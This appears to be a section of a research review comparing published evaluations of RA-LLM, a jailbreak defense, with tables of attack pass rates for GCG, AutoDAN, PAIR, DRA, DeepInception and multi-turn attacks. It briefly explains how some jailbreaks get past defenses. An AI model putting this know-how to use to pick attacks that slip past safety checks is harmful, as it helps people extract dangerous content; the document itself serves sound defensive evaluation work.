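Independent researchers have mostly confirmed that RA-LLM stops GCG attacks. For fluent jailbreaks and harmless requests, they generally report worse results than Cao and colleagues did. Their results also differ from one another, partly because their tests measure different things.

### The broadest comparison

In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran nine attacks against seven defenses on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, using 60 harmful questions. They reported the defense passing rate (DPR), the share of jailbreak prompts that a defense lets through. They counted only prompts that had already succeeded against the undefended model, so a defense gets no credit for blocking attacks the model would have refused anyway.

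| Attack | DPR on Llama-2 | DPR on Vicuna | DPR on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | 9.7% | not run |
| Unusual sampling settings | 5.8% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| PAIR | 59.7% | 23.4% | 54.3% |
| TAP | 67.1% | 23.4% | 48.5% |
| Handwritten templates | 57.9% | 41.8% | 15.2% |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 60.0% | 53.8% | 39.3% |
| Jailbroken (29 mixed methods) | 15.9% | 56.3% | 39.3% |
| AutoDAN | 76.8% | 60.7% | not run |
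| DeepInception (nested fiction) | no working prompts | 86.7% | 100% |
| Average | 38.1% | 40.6% | 48.0% |

The GCG result on Vicuna is close to what Cao and colleagues found. Most fluent jailbreaks succeeded far more often than GCG, as one would expect if RA-LLM works mainly by disrupting fragile strings.

The row for unusual sampling settings helps test the theory, because this attack gives RA-LLM no inserted text to break. The user sends the plain harmful question and changes only how randomly the model picks its words, so RA-LLM has to rely on the model refusing the question itself. This defense worked about 90% of the time or better on Llama-2 and Vicuna, but only 61% on GPT-3.5.

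Some of the most striking figures come from very few cases. The DeepInception results are 26 of 30 prompts on Vicuna, from six questions, and 13 of 13 on GPT-3.5, from three questions. AutoDAN beat undefended Llama-2 on only eight questions. The handwritten templates are much better evidence because they produced 13,161 working prompts on Vicuna, covering all 60 questions. RA-LLM let 5,498 of those prompts through.

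The averages can also mislead because they give every attack equal weight. DeepInception's 13 prompts on GPT-3.5 count as much as 5,000 template prompts. If each prompt counts equally instead, RA-LLM let through 24% on Llama-2, 38% on Vicuna and 26% on GPT-3.5. But the Llama-2 average also counts DeepInception as 0%, which wrongly lowers it, because RA-LLM had no working DeepInception prompts to block. Without that entry, the average is 42.9%.

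By the study's averages, RA-LLM did better than SmoothLLM on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where SmoothLLM let through about 65% of attacks, and slightly worse on Llama-2. Bergeron, which uses a second model to check prompts and replies, did better than both on every model. It let through an average of 10.8%, 29.1% and 16.9% of attacks, and it accepted more than 98% of harmless prompts.

### Harmless prompts and confused replies

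RA-LLM did considerably worse on harmless prompts than Bergeron, another defense. Xu and colleagues tested each defense on 805 harmless prompts, and RA-LLM answered 88.4% on Llama-2, 75.5% on Vicuna and 83.4% on GPT-3.5. Cao and colleagues had found almost no loss on Vicuna with 150 Bing questions.

The Vicuna figure may be wrong. RA-LLM is listed as answering 608 of the 805 prompts, the same count as a perplexity-based defense in the same table. Both figures also appear in a thesis from the same project, Xu's *Demystifying LLM Attacks And Defense* (2024). The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. On the other two models, which don't have this problem, RA-LLM still refused between 11% and 17% of harmless prompts.

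One likely cause is the problem in the apple example. Xu and colleagues also criticize phrase lists for often mistaking replies like "I'm sorry, I do not understand" for safety refusals. Detailed instructions probably produce more of these replies than short search questions do, because they have more parts that can stop making sense when words are missing.

Xu's team also measured how accurately phrase matching detects successful jailbreaks. They labeled a random sample of 1,068 replies by hand. Phrase matching agreed with the human labels 78% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4 and 92% for a small classifier the team had trained for the task. The 78% doesn't measure RA-LLM's own accuracy, because RA-LLM only has to recognize refusals, and a reply can avoid refusing without being harmful. But Cao and colleagues also used stock phrases to score their attacks, so the 78% is a reason to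 distrust small differences in their results.

Different phrase lists can also produce very different success rates. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used 19 automatic judges to score the same attacks on undefended Vicuna. GCG's success rate was 93% under a judge that matched patterns in the reply and 0% under one that checked only how the reply began.

The scores for answer quality are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues compared replies to harmless prompts against a standard reference, and RA-LLM scored lowest of three defenses on every model.

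| Base model | RA-LLM | SmoothLLM | Bergeron |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.89 | 9.13 | 8.01 |
| Llama-2 | 5.47 | 6.21 | 5.65 |
| Vicuna | 0.75 | 2.24 | 4.78 |

They call the differences minor, which is fair for Llama-2 but not for Vicuna. RA-LLM releases the original reply unchanged, so only its refusals should lower the score. If it refused a quarter of the prompts at random, it would keep about three quarters of undefended Vicuna's score, so a score of 0.75 would mean that undefended Vicuna scores about 1. That is well below the score with SmoothLLM, which alters the prompt before the model answers. Either RA-LLM refused the prompts Vicuna answered best, or the tested version didn't work as Cao and colleagues describe.

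Xu and colleagues also found that RA-LLM and SmoothLLM were significantly slower than the other defenses, particularly on complex requests, but they don't report running times. The slowness is consistent with the earlier cost estimate.

### Attacks tested against RA-LLM

Several papers test new attacks against RA-LLM. The researchers want their attacks to look strong, so they have little reason to tune the defense.

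The worst result for RA-LLM comes from DRA, an attack that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Making Them Ask and Answer*. DRA disguises a harmful request and gets the model to reconstruct it in its reply. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that harmful instructions in safety training mostly appear in the user's message, so the training protects less well against those in the model's own text. On Llama-2, at least 82 of 83 DRA prompts (98.8%) passed RA-LLM. Llama-2 reliably refuses plain harmful questions, but the shortened copies of a DRA prompt that RA-LLM tests don't contain one.

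GRAF, an attack from 2025, spreads a request over several turns of conversation. In a test on GPT-4o-mini, RA-LLM cut GRAF's success rate by 26%. The test used only five copies and applied the defense only to the last turn, so the earlier turns reached the model intact. If each copy of a jailbreak has a 30% chance of being refused, five copies catch it 47% of the time, compared with 76% for 20 copies. A 20-copy vote on the whole conversation might have worked better, but it would have required much more computation.

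*Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026) tests an attack on agents, including one that works with hospital records. Agents are models that carry out tasks in several steps. RA-LLM made the attack less effective, but success rates still ranged from 38% to 63%.

Other papers found RA-LLM much harder to bypass. *VERA* (2025) trains a model to write many varied, fluent jailbreaks. At its default threshold, RA-LLM let through only 2.50% of VERA's prompts, 3.79% of GCG's and none of AutoDAN's. According to the paper, deleting tokens breaks AutoDAN's fixed patterns, while a few of VERA's more varied prompts still work.

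EnsembleSHAP (2026), which presents a method for explaining the decisions of defenses like RA-LLM, also tested RA-LLM, with mostly favorable results. With the threshold lowered to a stricter 0.1, GCG succeeded 1% of the time and AutoDAN 10%, but DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a family of handwritten role-play prompts, still succeeded 32% of the time.

The *TeleAI-Safety* benchmark is less likely to favor a particular result, because Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared 29 defenses and had developed none of the leading ones. They name RA-LLM as one of the stronger defenses on Vicuna across multiple attacks. RA-LLM can rank well and still let many fluent jailbreaks through, because many of the other defenses let through more.

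### The newest test

In *EvoDefense* (May 2026), Li, Hou and colleagues compared their defense with six others, including RA-LLM. They used 320 harmful requests to compute attacks on four undefended open models, then sent the same attacks to the defended versions. For harmless prompts, they report a win rate, which is the share of replies that a judging model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

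| Base model | GCG success, without and with RA-LLM | AutoDAN success, without and with RA-LLM | Win rate, without and with RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 59.1%, 27.8% | 50.9%, 38.8% | 79.8%, 42.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.1%, 5.3% | 5.0%, 46.3% | 80.7%, 46.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 66.9%, 18.8% | 67.2%, 48.8% | 72.2%, 23.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.1%, 26.6% | 72.5%, 58.1% | 92.6%, 37.9% |

RA-LLM again reduced GCG's success rate substantially and AutoDAN's by less, except on Llama 3, where AutoDAN's success rate apparently rose from 5.0% to 46.3% with RA-LLM. RA-LLM can't cause such an increase, because it either releases the model's original reply or refuses. If the model generates a new reply, chance might turn a few failures into successes, but not for 41% of the prompts.

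The other defenses in the study also show a jump in attack success on Llama 3. One of them, Self Defense, uses a model to check whether a reply is harmful, so it shouldn't create new successful attacks either. The most likely explanation is that the undefended figure came from different prompts or settings.

The win rates raise a similar doubt. To lower Vicuna's win rate from 72.2% to 23.8% through refusals alone, RA-LLM would have to reject about two thirds of the prompts on which Vicuna would have won. But in the 2024 comparison, it refused a quarter of harmless prompts on the same model. The true loss is probably larger than Cao and colleagues measured, but these win rates are weak evidence of how large.

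Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, and RA-LLM did well. AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that discovers jailbreak strategies by trial and error, was given up to 20 rounds against each defended model. RA-LLM held its success rate to 10.3% on Qwen, 15.6% on Llama 3, 5.6% on Vicuna and 18.8% on Mistral, compared with 30.5% to 45.3% without a defense. On Vicuna, RA-LLM tied with the paper's own defense.

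This result is better evidence than the 0% that Cao and colleagues reported for their adaptive searches, because the attack found some jailbreaks. It still isn't an upper limit on attack success, since ordinary AutoDAN prompts succeeded 48.8% of the time on the same defended Vicuna.

### Why the AutoDAN results disagree

Across these tests, the share of AutoDAN prompts that get past RA-LLM ranges from 0% to 77%.

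| Test | Base model | What the percentage counts | AutoDAN result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VERA* | not compared here | bypass rate, t = 0.2 | 0% |
| EnsembleSHAP | not compared here | success rate, t = 0.1 | 10% |
| Cao and colleagues | Guanaco-7B | all attack prompts | 16.7% |
| Cao and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | all attack prompts | 42.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | all attack prompts | 48.8% |
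| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | prompts that beat the undefended model | 60.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | prompts that beat the undefended model | 76.8% |

Much of the variation in bypass rates comes from what each test counts. AutoDAN made 4,022 attempts on Llama-2 to produce 56 working prompts, and 43 of those passed RA-LLM. That is 77% of the working prompts but about 1% of all attempts. A very low bypass rate can therefore mean that the defense works or that the base model was already refusing nearly everything.

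The Vicuna results look more alike when the pass rate is calculated as a share of the prompts that worked without a defense. That rate is about 46% in Cao and colleagues' test, 61% in Xu and colleagues' and 73% in Li and colleagues'. All three rates are high, and none supports the idea that deletion reliably breaks AutoDAN.

The threshold also affects the results. With 20 copies, RA-LLM rejects a request after three refusals at t = 0.1, compared with five at the default. If the model has a 20% chance of refusing each copy of a jailbreak, RA-LLM rejects the jailbreak 79% of the time at the lower threshold and 37% at the default. This could account for much of the difference between EnsembleSHAP's 10% and the higher figures.

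Changing only the base model affects the results, as the gap between Vicuna and Guanaco in Cao and colleagues' own test shows. The prompts may differ too. Xu and colleagues note that AutoDAN's code changed significantly in February 2024, after they had finished their evaluation.

The choice of judge probably matters less for AutoDAN than for other attacks. In the *TeleAI-Safety* test, AutoDAN's success rate on undefended Vicuna was between 49% and 51% with all 19 judges, while GCG's ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the judge.

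### Evidence from current models

The newest base models in these tests of RA-LLM, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, date from 2024. Li and colleagues tested several defenses on GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, but not RA-LLM. The closest substitute for a test of RA-LLM on newer models is an August 2026 audit of similar defenses on newer open models, which also leaves out RA-LLM.

For *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources. Without any defense, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The jailbreaks' average success rate across the six models was 13.33%. The five defenses tried on these prompts barely changed that average, and the best lowered it by 2.67 percentage points.

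SmoothLLM, RA-LLM's closest relative, raised the average to 15.17%. On Phi-4, successful jailbreaks rose from 24 to 38. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random character changes keep the meaning of a fluent jailbreak intact but disturb the wording the model has learned to refuse.

RA-LLM would not have caused that increase, because it never releases a reply to an altered copy of the prompt. SmoothLLM does, so it can give the user a harmful answer that the original prompt would not have produced. RA-LLM's low threshold for rejecting a prompt also makes it stricter than SmoothLLM, which follows the majority of its copies.

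The base model also matters for RA-LLM, which depends on the model's own refusals. On the four models that refused every attack, RA-LLM would have had no successful attacks to stop, but it could still have refused harmless requests. It could have helped only on Phi-4 and Granite, whose refusals are the least reliable.

Self-Denoised Smoothing, another defense in the audit, gives a rough idea of what might happen there. It hides 30% of the tokens, the same share that RA-LLM deletes, and asks the model to fill in the gaps before a majority vote. On Granite, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 28%, but on Phi-4 it rose from 24% to 36%. Pratap and colleagues argue that the visible 70% of a role-play prompt almost determines the rest. RA-LLM doesn't ask the model to restore anything, but a model that can rebuild the missing text can probably also follow the prompt without it.

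Models that refused single prompts still complied when the attacker split a request across four harmless-looking turns. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts but complied 75.7% of the time when requests were split, even with a monitor checking the conversation. RA-LLM would probably have done poorly too, because shortening a polite, harmless-looking message gives the model no new reason to refuse it.
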